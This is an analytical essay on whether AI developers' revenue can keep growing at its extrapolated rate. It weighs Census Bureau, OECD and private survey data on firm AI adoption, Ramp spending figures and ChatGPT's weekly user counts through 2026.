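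FutureSearch chose the $100 billion target because the scenario required it, then looked for a way to reach it. This shows that the figure is possible, but not that it is likely. In an interview for Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, FutureSearch called OpenAI's projection of $125 billion by 2029 "plausible in theory but highly implausible in practice".

The outlook has since improved. A more recent forecast from FutureSearch puts OpenAI's run rate at $63–68 billion at the end of 2026, with a median of roughly $95 billion for late June 2027. That median almost exactly matches the total in the original table, but the forecast assumes growth of only 20–25% a quarter in early 2027, or a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 a year. OpenAI could therefore reach the scenario's revenue on time and still be growing much too slowly to stay on the trend line of 4.1-fold annual growth.

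### Why the growth might not continue

All of these forecasts are based on only a few years of data. Dean drew his trend from two years of one company's revenue, and the combined series for Anthropic and OpenAI goes back only to 2023. Monthly and quarterly figures add data points, but they cover the same few companies during the same boom, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a boom ends.

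The longer history of other companies would have suggested much slower growth. In *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, the research institute Epoch AI found no company that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within three years. OpenAI was then projecting revenue growth from $13 billion in 2025 to about $96 billion in 2028. The precedents already look like a poor guide, because Anthropic's revenue run rate grew about ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. But growing to $100 billion faster than earlier companies did is only weak evidence about the next tenfold increase, since no company has yet had annual sales of $1 trillion.

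OpenAI's own forecast was also far below the extrapolated line. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company expected revenue of about $280 billion for 2030. The line gives $23 trillion for the end of that year, around 80 times as much. OpenAI is only one company, and it made its forecast before most of this year's growth, but neither fact comes close to explaining such a large gap.

There is also no agreed level of revenue that would mark a transformation. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this for AI that can do all human work, and it had to guess the level for Automated Coder as well. Fast growth makes this less of a problem. If revenue quadruples every year, choosing a threshold ten times too low makes the predicted date only about 20 months too early, compared with more than three years if revenue doubles every year. The choice of threshold therefore matters most if growth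 slows, which would already put the forecast in doubt.

The supply of chips could slow growth even if demand stays strong. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027. For revenue to grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, developers' revenue per unit of computing power would have to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. They could achieve this for a while by making their models more efficient or using a larger share of the chips to serve customers. Dean also expected growth in chip production to slow sharply after 2027, from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25, just when revenue would have to rise by the largest amounts to stay on the extrapolated line.

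The most serious risk is probably that the first markets become saturated, because this would be hard to see coming. Suppose the work AI can currently do well is worth $1 trillion a year to developers, and revenue follows a logistic curve towards that ceiling from the same starting point and initial growth rate as the Project's line. Revenue would be $79 billion at the end of 2026, compared with $82 billion on the line, and $267 billion at the end of 2027, compared with $336 billion. The difference would become unmistakable only at the end of 2028, when revenue would be $605 billion instead of $1.4 trillion.

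Programming may reach such a ceiling first. To use round, invented numbers, if the world had 30 million programmers who each cost their employers $50,000 a year, their total pay would be $1.5 trillion. AI developers who collected a fifth of that would earn $300 billion a year. Even this very successful coding business would fall short of the $340 billion that the line requires by the end of 2027. To stay on the line through 2028, AI developers would have to find another trillion dollars a year, mostly from people who don't write software.

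## How many firms use AI, according to government surveys

If AI developers are winning customers outside software, surveys of firms should show it. The largest is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of American firms with employees used AI, compared with 17.3% in mid-November 2025. Both figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied. How well they measure the spread of AI depends on the wording of the question, which the Bureau has changed twice, and on how much weight large employers should get.

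### How the survey works

Each year the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million firms and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each firm receives the questionnaire once every twelve weeks and answers about the previous two weeks. The sample covers employers of every size, including companies with many sites, but not self-employed people without employees. It also excludes farms, railways, religious organisations, public administration and some other categories, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

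Answering the Census Bureau's survey is voluntary, and most firms don't. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that about 117,000 firms, or roughly 10% of the sample, answered the extra questions about AI that the Bureau included from November 2025 to February 2026.

The Bureau corrects for this by grouping firms by state, sector and size, and giving more weight to replies from groups that reply less often. It can't correct for differences it doesn't observe, so if managers' enthusiasm for AI affects whether they reply, the result will be wrong by an unknown amount. The size correction is also coarse, because the Bureau puts all firms with 20 or more employees in one class, whether they have 25 or 25,000.

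Sampling error is a smaller problem for the national figure. The 117,000 replies came from six surveys, or about 19,500 each. For a share p and n replies, the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a share of 25% and a sample of 19,500 firms, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. The difference between two consecutive surveys has a standard error of about 0.44 points, and so a 90% margin of about ±0.7 points. The true margin is somewhat wider because weighting firms unequally adds to the error. A half-point change from one fortnight to the next is therefore within the margin of error, although people often report it as news.

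### The national figures

The Bureau first asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and 17.3% of firms said yes in the first survey with the new question.

The jump is consistent with how firms use AI. Among the adopters Bonney and colleagues studied, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in information technology. Production was one of the least common uses. A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements but not to make bread could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

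Ramp, a financial technology firm with its own measure of AI adoption, welcomed the change in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. It rejected the criticism of the new wording that the uses of AI it picks up are weaker because they are not tied to production. A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed the change because the Bureau would no longer be able to track growth from 2023 onwards. The new question is better for measuring how many firms use AI now, but its results do not form a continuous series with the old ones.

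Adoption grew by a factor of about 2.7 under the old wording and then by about 1.45 under the new one, which multiply to about 3.9. The rise from 3.7% to 25.0% in about three years looks nearly sevenfold because it also includes the increase caused by the new question. Adoption grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year under the old wording and about 1.5 a year under the new one.

Growth on the new wording has sped up, which is easier to see in averages than in single surveys. Six consecutive surveys cover each panel exactly once, so averaging them compares one full sample with another. Calculated from Kent Applied's table, the averages are:

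| Six surveys ending | Average share using AI | Rise in twelve weeks | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | – | – |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points | 1.3 |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points | 1.5 |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points | 1.6 |

Proportional growth rose, whereas it would slow near the top of an S-curve. The survey therefore shows no sign yet of a ceiling near a quarter of firms. The last row covers different firms from the first three because the Bureau replaced its whole sample in late July. But the surveys just before and after the change put adoption at 21.5% and 21.8%, so the new sample probably explains little of the increase.

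The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms said they did, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Six months after the start and end of that period, actual use was 20.6% and 25.0%, so firms recently adopted AI slightly faster than they had planned. TechInformed describes research that found adoption was at first below firms' expectations, then above them, and came close to them only in late 2025. The researchers thought firms might be learning to judge where AI was useful, but wanted a longer data series before relying on that explanation.

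### Why large firms raise the total

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that, on average across the six surveys to 4 October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. Size makes little difference below 50 employees, though the rate for firms with one to four employees, 23.3%, was slightly higher than for those with five to nineteen. Bonney and colleagues describe the relationship between firm size and AI use as J-shaped.

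The national figure gives every firm the same importance, so it mostly describes small firms. An alternative is to weight each firm by the number of people it employs. If a is the adoption rate in a size class, the two totals are

firm-weighted rate = Σ (share of firms × a)

employment-weighted rate = Σ (share of employment × a)

Figures from the Federal Reserve that TechInformed reports show how different the two sets of weights are. The middle row of this table is what remains after subtracting the other two, and its adoption rate, like that of the first row, is a rounded combination of several size classes:

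| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share using AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–249 | 4.1% | 17.2% | about 30% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The total is 23% when weighted by firms and 34% when weighted by employment. The two differ because the largest class counts for more than half of the employment-weighted total but less than a hundredth of the firm-weighted total.

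The actual gap is wider than this sketch suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses data on each firm, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Adoption keeps rising with size within the largest size class. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50% and 60% used AI. If the ratio of 32 to 18 still held in October, the employment-weighted figure would have been about 41%.

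Employment weighting is better for studying AI's effect on workers, but it is easy to misread. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that it approximates the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI. This is different from the share of workers who use AI. If a supermarket chain with 200,000 staff uses AI only to set prices, all 200,000 count, including the shelf stackers.

The survey can also miss workers' use of AI that their firm never officially adopted. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for tasks at 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figure was 41%. Some staff evidently use a chatbot at work without their firm counting it as use in a function such as marketing. Other firms use AI in a function, but their workers don't use it for their own tasks.

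Other surveys of American firms have found much higher rates. One by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put the employment-weighted share at 78% in November 2025, compared with 18% in the BTOS. TechInformed suggests that the concentration of employment in large firms partly explains the gap. Weighting the BTOS by employment raises its figure only to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. The other 46 must come from differences in the questions, the samples and the people who answer.

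### The apparent fall among large firms in summer 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling among large American companies. The chart used a six-survey average of BTOS responses to the old question. In Willison's reconstruction of it, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that used AI peaked at about 14% in July and fell to about 12% by the end of August.

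In November, Mint was still reporting a sharp fall in AI use at the largest businesses, and said demand for the technology looked "surprisingly flimsy". The Bureau had planned to publish the results behind that article on 9 October, but a government shutdown delayed them until 20 November. By then, the Bureau had already started asking the broader question.

The timing of the fall suggests that a change in the survey sample may explain it. On 14 July 2025, the Bureau began surveying an entirely new sample of firms. If the new sample happened to contain fewer large firms that used AI, the rate would drop even if no firm had changed its use of AI. Averaging would then make the sudden drop look like a gradual decline.

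Suppose 14% of large firms in the old sample used AI, compared with 11% in the new one. Each survey of the new sample replaces one of the six surveys in the average and lowers the average by half a percentage point. After four surveys, or eight weeks, the average has fallen steadily from 14% to 12%.

A difference of that size between two samples would not be unusual, because few large firms answer the survey. They make up 0.9% of all firms, so if they reply at the same rate as the rest, they account for about 1,050 of the 117,000 replies in a full cycle. For a share of 14%, that gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. The difference between two separate samples then has a 90% margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is larger than the fall that Apollo reported.

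Even so, the new sample may have exaggerated a real fall rather than created one. Hartley's survey of American workers, which is independent of the Bureau's sample, also found less use of generative AI at work in September 2025 than in June.

The Bureau's data can't confirm whether large firms retreated from AI in the summer of 2025. The shutdown left a gap in the series, and the Bureau changed the question's wording when it resumed collection, so the data don't show whether large firms recovered on the old question. On the new one, their average rose from around 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October, so any retreat did not last long.

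### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

The Bureau made the second change of wording because of an executive order, not to improve measurement. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Since 19 October, the Bureau has asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that it was formerly called artificial intelligence.

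The new name could easily confuse respondents. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* points out that in the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human beings. A dentist whose software transcribes her notes might hesitate to say she had used superintelligence.

In the first survey with the new wording, 24.2% of firms said yes, down from 24.6% in the previous survey, a change well within the sampling error. The share that said no fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, and the share that didn't know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The rise in "do not know" is more than ten times its standard error, so chance doesn't explain it.

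The new name is the most obvious explanation for the rise, but the Bureau also changed the examples in the question. The version it announced in December 2025 mentioned machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. The new version lists more uses, including marketing, product design, coding, forecasting, pricing and quality control. A manager who is sure that the firm does no "machine learning" may be less sure that none of its software helps with forecasts or prices. The Bureau has not publicly explained the rise, and it didn't ask some firms the old question and others the new one, which would have separated the two effects.

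The change seems to have had little effect on the adoption rate itself. The Bureau had surveyed the panel in the first "Super Intelligence" survey twelve weeks earlier, when 21.8% of firms said yes, so that panel's share rose by 2.4 points. The next panel's share rose by 2.6 points, from 22.4% to 25.0%. Both increases are close to the 2.5-point rise in the six-survey average over the previous twelve weeks.

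This comparison is imperfect because only about a tenth of each panel replies, and the same firms may not reply each time. It also assumes that adoption would have kept rising at its earlier pace. Still, if the new name had put off many firms that use AI, the two panels should have shown a smaller rise or a fall. The extra "do not know" answers probably came mostly from firms that would otherwise have said no.

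Anyone who follows the series should therefore calculate the share that said yes from all firms, not only from those that gave a definite answer. Calculated the second way, the share rose from 27.2% to 28.1% in the same fortnight that the published rate fell, because so many firms moved out of the "no" column.

### Official surveys in other countries

Surveys elsewhere find roughly similar totals. Across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, 20.3% of firms used AI in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). The BTOS figure for the US was just under 18% at the end of that year. The gap is much wider among firms with at least 250 employees, with 52.1% using AI in the OECD figures and around 30% in the BTOS in early 2026.

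Different reference periods may explain part of the gap between the BTOS and OECD figures for large firms, though probably not all of it, so it would be rash to conclude that large American firms are behind. The BTOS covers only the previous two weeks, whereas Kommersant gives the OECD figures for a whole year. A company that tried an AI tool in March and dropped it in June would count as a user in an annual survey but not in a two-week survey in December. Large companies also have more departments and projects, and so more chances to have used AI at some point in a year.

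For older technologies, the OECD reports that 54.6% of firms used cloud computing and 37.7% used data analytics in 2025. Large firms led in both, but the gap was narrowest for cloud computing, which 84.1% of them used, about one and a half times the average for all firms. For AI, the ratio was about two and a half. Small firms can rent either cloud computing or AI in small amounts without much expertise, so the wider gap for AI suggests that something other than access is holding them back. The OECD expects the AI ratio to narrow to 1.8 by the end of the decade, with over 80% of large firms and about 45% of all firms using AI.

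Ukraine is a rare case in which the same official survey covers two successive years. The country's central bank found that 13.1% of firms used AI in May 2025 and 23.4% in August 2026, according to Minfin's *Український бізнес масово переходить на ШІ* (2026). The share grew by a factor of about 1.6 per year, close to the American rate, while the country was at war.

The Ukrainian survey is small, with about 650 firms in each round, so the increase of 10.3 points has a 90% margin of error of about 3.5 points. The survey also calls for caution because the share of firms that had, or expected, a high level of automation through AI rose from 2% to 46.8% in fifteen months. Firms can't have reorganised that quickly, so the answers must mostly reflect a change in what managers expected or in how they understood the question. The question about current use is less open to this problem, but the same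 managers answered it, so those answers may be affected too.

The regular BTOS question covers only whether a firm uses AI, so even a larger sample wouldn't show how much the firm uses it. The British government's most recent study, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), combines a survey with in-depth interviews. It covers the share of firms that use AI, the percentage of staff who use it, how often they use it and what the firm spends on it.

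### What each side takes from the figures

People who expect AI to spread slowly can point first to how few firms use it. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, three quarters of American firms don't report using AI in an average fortnight, even when the question covers every part of the business. Tabarrok adds that few firms have noticed an effect on their workforce. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau asked how AI had affected total employment over the previous six months, and 95.7% reported no change. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases, as they had been two years earlier.

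The series is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the only sudden jump so far came from the Bureau's new question. But most theories of diffusion would predict a steady rise at this stage, so this is only weak evidence for their view.

The fast-transformation view depends more on the direction of adoption than on its level. Adoption rose by 2.5 percentage points in the twelve weeks to early October 2026, compared with 1.0 points in the twelve weeks to mid-April. It is also well above average among large employers, which matter most for wages and output. Supporters can also argue, as Ramp does, that the Census Bureau undercounted users for two years. That is a fair correction to the 2025 level, but it doesn't raise the growth rate, which was about the same before and after the bureau changed its survey.

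The evidence that adoption is accelerating comes from only three twelve-week intervals. If adoption kept rising by 2.5 percentage points every twelve weeks, it would rise by about 11 points a year, and about a third of firms would use AI by autumn 2027. That would be fast compared with the spread of electric motors, but most firms would still not be using AI.

An increase of this size also cannot explain the growth in developers' revenue. The share of American firms using AI grew by a factor of about 1.5 in a year when Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold. If Anthropic's business customers resemble American firms in general, the remaining growth, a factor of about eight, must have come from higher spending per adopter, a larger share of that spending for Anthropic, or both.

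## How deeply firms use AI

Private surveys usually find far more AI users among American firms than the Census Bureau does. Even when weighted by employment, the BTOS figure was 46 percentage points below the Atlanta Fed's 78%, and the Atlanta Fed's figure is not unusual. A US Chamber of Commerce survey found that 66% of small businesses use AI this year, according to Texas Border Business (2026), and Goldman Sachs found 86% among alumni of its small-business programme. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a worldwide McKinsey survey worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function.

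Payment records give a figure in between. Ramp provides company cards and pays invoices, so it can count how many of its customers pay for AI. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) puts the share at 50.4% in March. Most of the evidence on how deeply firms use AI comes from the same private sources, and it is much less impressive than their adoption rates.

### Why the surveys disagree

The Atlanta Fed's question is worded so broadly that a firm can easily count as an AI user. The survey is the American part of *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a four-country study of nearly 6,000 executives that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the executives selected the technologies their business currently used from a list that included text generation, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A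 warehouse with one robot could therefore count even if nobody there used a chatbot. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used something on the list, but only 41% used the most common item, text generation with large language models.

The BTOS covers only the past two weeks, whereas the executives reported "current" use. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) shows how much the period can matter. Of the 5,512 people surveyed, 51.8% had used generative AI for work at some point, but only 37.4% had used it in the previous week. If the Atlanta Fed's 78% fell in the same proportion, it would be 56%, and the 46-point gap would shrink by 22 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because a firm counts as a user if any employee used AI during the two weeks.

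Survey results also depend on who answers. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives because executives have the best view of how AI will affect their own firms. Atlanta Fed staff verify the American respondents' identities and don't pay them, since paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who make up as many as 80% of respondents by one estimate. But real executives can also overstate use. An executive who has bought a licence for every employee may count the firm as a user even if staff haven't used the software recently.

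Some samples make a high figure for AI use almost certain. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 leaders directly involved in their companies' AI projects, so companies without such projects would almost never appear. McKinsey's sample is broader, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, but IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) reports that 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weights the responses by each country's share of world output, which corrects for geography but not for firm size.

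| Survey or index | Who is in it | Whom it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm Data on AI | Executives who agreed to join regular survey panels | New firms, and executives unwilling to join a panel |
| McKinsey | Staff at all levels, many of them at very large organisations | Most small firms |
| Goldman Sachs | Owners who have been through its programme | Large firms, and owners who never joined the programme |
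| US Chamber of Commerce | Small businesses, 41% of which use at least six technology platforms | Large firms, and perhaps less digital small ones |
| Ramp | Businesses that use its cards or pay bills through it | Firms that pay by other means or use only free tools |

Most of these sources agree better about the speed of adoption than about its level. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the steepness k is the annual change in

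ln(f / (1 − f))

where f is the share using AI. With Goldman Sachs's 2025 figure from The Tribune, the calculation gives:

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share | k per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (November 2026) | 0.5 |
| Ramp customers | 35% (March 2025) | 50.4% (March 2026) | 0.6 |
| British firms in Firm Data on AI | 61% (February–April 2025) | 71% (November 2025–January 2026) | 0.6 |
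| Goldman Sachs alumni | 77% (2025) | 86% (August 2026) | 0.6 |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 58% (2025) | 66% (2026) | 0.3 |

Adoption under a loose definition of "using AI" may be further along a similar curve than adoption under a strict one. With k at 0.6, adoption takes about five years to go from 25% to 86%. This isn't a reliable forecast, because each estimate of k comes from only two surveys and assumes that the measure will eventually approach 100%. But the loosest measures have little room left to rise. If firms that already count as users keep expanding their use of AI, only measures of depth will show it.

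### Light use by executives and their staff

The 69% in *Firm Data on AI* is closer to the share of employees whose firm uses AI than to the share of firms that use it, because Yotzov and colleagues weighted the American, British and German replies by employment. They left the Australian replies unweighted and averaged the countries by number of replies. The figure was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

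The average of 1.5 hours a week for executives' own use also depends on some assumptions. Executives chose between four answers: not at all (28%), up to one hour (41%), one to five hours (24%) and more than five (7%). Yotzov and colleagues assigned a number of hours to each answer and took the average:

0.28 × 0 + 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 7.5 ≈ 1.5

The 7% who use AI most account for more than a third of the total, and their average of 7.5 hours is a guess. Even if they averaged 15 hours, the overall figure would rise only to about 2 hours.

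Employees gave similar answers to executives. A survey of about 3,000 Americans in December 2025 found an average of 1.8 hours of AI use a week, and a British survey found about two. These averages include people who don't use AI, so use could still be very heavy in a few occupations.

Most executives saw little effect from AI, which is unsurprising given such limited use. Over the previous three years, 89% said AI had not changed sales per employee, and more than 90% reported no change in employment. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%.

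The same executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% and a 0.7% fall in employment over the next three years. Only 75% expected their firms to use AI in that period, up from 69%, so a productivity gain almost five times the earlier one would require much deeper use. Yotzov and colleagues trust the forecasts partly because executives' past predictions of their own sales were informative. But their chart shows that firms predicting ten points more sales growth than others achieved only about five points more. Predicting the effects of a new technology is probably harder than predicting next year's sales.

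Some researchers find larger gains by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, lists a study of European and American firms from 2019 to 2024 in which adoption raised output per worker by about 4%, mostly at large firms. It also lists a French study that found gains from AI in computer security and slight losses from AI in administration. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies with deeper adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. That comparison can't show whether AI raises productivity, because companies with less productive staff may be keener to try it.

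### Scaling agents without higher profits

McKinsey's survey offers the clearest sign that large firms are moving beyond chatbots. In May and June 2026, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The large-firm figure comes from 595 people, and if the previous year's group was about as big, the 90% margin of error for the change is roughly ±4.5 points, so the 13-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

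An organisation counts as "scaling" agents if its respondent judges that it has moved beyond experimenting and piloting in at least one business function. It could therefore be among the 40% even if only its programmers used agents. The shares within any single function are much lower. Across organisations of all sizes, 12% were scaling agents in information technology, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

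The survey shows no matching improvement in profits. About 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and also described its value as significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. They may be overestimating their gains, or their employers may not yet have found a way to turn the saved time into more sales or lower costs. Agents deployed this spring would also have had little time to affect a full year's earnings.

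Goldman Sachs's survey of small-business owners shows a similar gap between use and integration. In August 2026, 15% of all owners had fully integrated AI into their core operations, which was 18% of those who used it. Goldman Sachs's *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact* (2026) reported full integration at 14% in a smaller survey in January and February. The rise is one percentage point, well within sampling error, if the 14% was a share of all owners, or four points if it was a share of AI users.

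How the owners use AI has changed more. Among owners who use it, the share doing so for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share writing marketing material with it fell from 74% to 65%. Using AI to help decide whether the firm can afford another van matters more to the business than using it to write advertisements. But about three quarters of the owners using AI had no formal policy for their employees' use of it, so much of this use is probably still informal.

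### What firms pay for

Payment records avoid some of the problems of surveys because nobody has to remember or interpret anything. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) argues for this reason that its index is more reliable than surveys, and compares its March figure of 50.4% with a government figure of 18.9%. The index counts subscriptions to chatbots and coding agents, fees for using models through other software, and rented computing power. It misses free use and includes subscriptions that nobody uses.

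The larger problem is that Ramp's customers are not typical firms. Ramp (2026) found that 80% of its venture-backed customers paid for AI, and such start-ups are rare in the wider economy. But an excess of technology companies does not explain the whole gap between Ramp's figures and the BTOS. According to Kharazian's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, 74% of technology firms and 36% of retailers on Ramp paid for AI in late 2025. Even the retailers' rate was about twice the BTOS rate for all firms. Ramp's customers must therefore differ from other firms in the same trade, probably because firms that manage their spending through new software are also more willing to try AI.

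The bias matters less for changes over time, as long as the mix of customers stays similar. Monthly spending on AI by businesses on Ramp quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026. The share paying for AI rose about 1.4-fold over almost the same year, so spending per paying business rose about 2.8-fold if the number of businesses in the data didn't grow. Kharazian (2026) reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that the share paying both OpenAI and Anthropic doubled from 8% to 16%. He suggests that these firms may want different models for different tasks, or be trying out a second supplier before dropping one.

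Ramp has since shifted its attention from adoption to spending per employee. Its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* justifies this by claiming that the share of businesses using AI is rapidly approaching 100%. That is hard to reconcile with Ramp's own index, which stood at 56% in July, according to TechInformed. The new figures are still useful because they show how uneven spending is. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month, roughly the price of one cheap subscription. Firms in the top 10% spent $611, and those in the top 1% spent about $7,450.

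### Whether light use will deepen quickly

These figures are consistent with the slow-diffusion view. Firms got access to AI quickly, but most have barely begun to reorganise their work, the step Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest. McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan likewise thinks that organisations' ability to absorb change increasingly limits adoption. Only a quarter of respondents outside the small group with large gains said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows around AI.

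On the fast-transformation view, this light use leaves a lot of room for spending to grow, even if no more firms adopt AI. About 160 million people work in the United States. If their employers all spent as much on AI per worker as the median firm on Ramp, the total would be about $22 billion a year. If they spent as much as the top 10%, it would be about $1.2 trillion, or 1% of world output, though some of that money would go to suppliers other than the frontier developers.

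The heaviest spenders probably don't show where ordinary firms are heading, though, because Ramp's definition of AI spending includes what companies pay for models that run inside their own products. If a start-up with ten employees sells AI tutoring to a million pupils, its bill depends on the number of pupils and is a poor guide to how the employees work. A plumbing firm could never spend that much per employee by using AI more thoroughly.

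Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that even among the top 1% of firms, AI spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Summer holidays may explain the fall, and estimates for such a small group are volatile. Prices had also dropped by 41% since March, so firms could have spent less while using AI more.

Data that follow the same firms over time remove the need to guess whether one firm will come to resemble another. The best such data come from *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which measures the amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, generated for its customers. The total grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025 accounted for about half of that growth. Their use grew nearly fourfold over the period, a rate of about sixfold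 a year.

Use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers. If firms deepened their use only as they gained experience, early adopters should have accelerated sooner. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers broadly. Better models or new features could explain this. The pattern is evidence against the idea that use inside firms has to grow slowly because people learn slowly.

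Growth in the amount of text is weaker evidence that AI is doing four times as much work, because a newer model may write a longer answer to the same question without replacing any more labour. The customers are also unusually large. Among American public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for companies without the product. All five researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and outsiders don't have the data to check the result.

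The British panel in *Firm Data on AI* suggests that use deepened more slowly there. Executives' average AI use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week between early 2025 and the following winter, while the share who never used AI fell from 45% to 25%. Average use among those who did use AI therefore rose only from about 1.6 to 1.9 hours. Most of the increase came from executives who had started using AI, with relatively little from existing users doing more. The panel's membership can change between surveys, so they may not cover exactly the same people.

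McKinsey found that the 552 people who answered its survey in both 2025 and 2026 gave answers matching those of the full sample, so a change in who took part is unlikely to explain the flat profit figures. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Firms in the BTOS, by contrast, have recently adopted AI slightly faster than they planned. Managers seem to be better at predicting whether they will adopt AI than how soon they will reorganise around it.

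## How many people use AI and how often

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, twelve times as many as in November 2023. Unlike surveys of firms, user counts include people who use a chatbot at home, but someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who uses AI all day.

### ChatGPT's weekly users

A weekly active user is a person who uses a product at least once in seven days. OpenAI does its own counting, and a person with two accounts might count twice. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the totals OpenAI has announced, and ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reported the 1.2 billion on 29 September. The growth rates follow from those totals:

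| Period | Weekly users | Annual growth factor | Users added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to March 2025 | 100 million to 500 million | 3.2 | 24 million |
| March to October 2025 | 500 million to 800 million | 2.5 | 48 million |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | 1.5 | 34 million |

ChatGPT's percentage growth has slowed a lot. If it had kept growing after March 2025 at its initial rate, it would have had about 2.8 billion weekly users by September 2026. On a logistic curve, the number of users added per month peaks when adoption reaches half its ceiling. If that peak came in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had roughly 650 million users, the ceiling would be about 1.3 billion. But three years of one product's growth is weak evidence for a ceiling, and the most recent months don't fit the curve well.

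OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was still just short in late July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The target was ambitious, since ChatGPT would have ended the year with only about 935 million users even if it had kept adding 48 million a month after October. CTV News also mentions stronger competition. OpenAI's count would exclude people who switched to another chatbot, so chatbot use overall may have slowed less than ChatGPT use.

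At the end of August, OpenAI announced a billion "active users" of its models, without mentioning ChatGPT or saying that the count was weekly. A month later it reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported in *OpenAI* that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said the count had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in 60 days. At that growth rate, the number of users would triple in a year.

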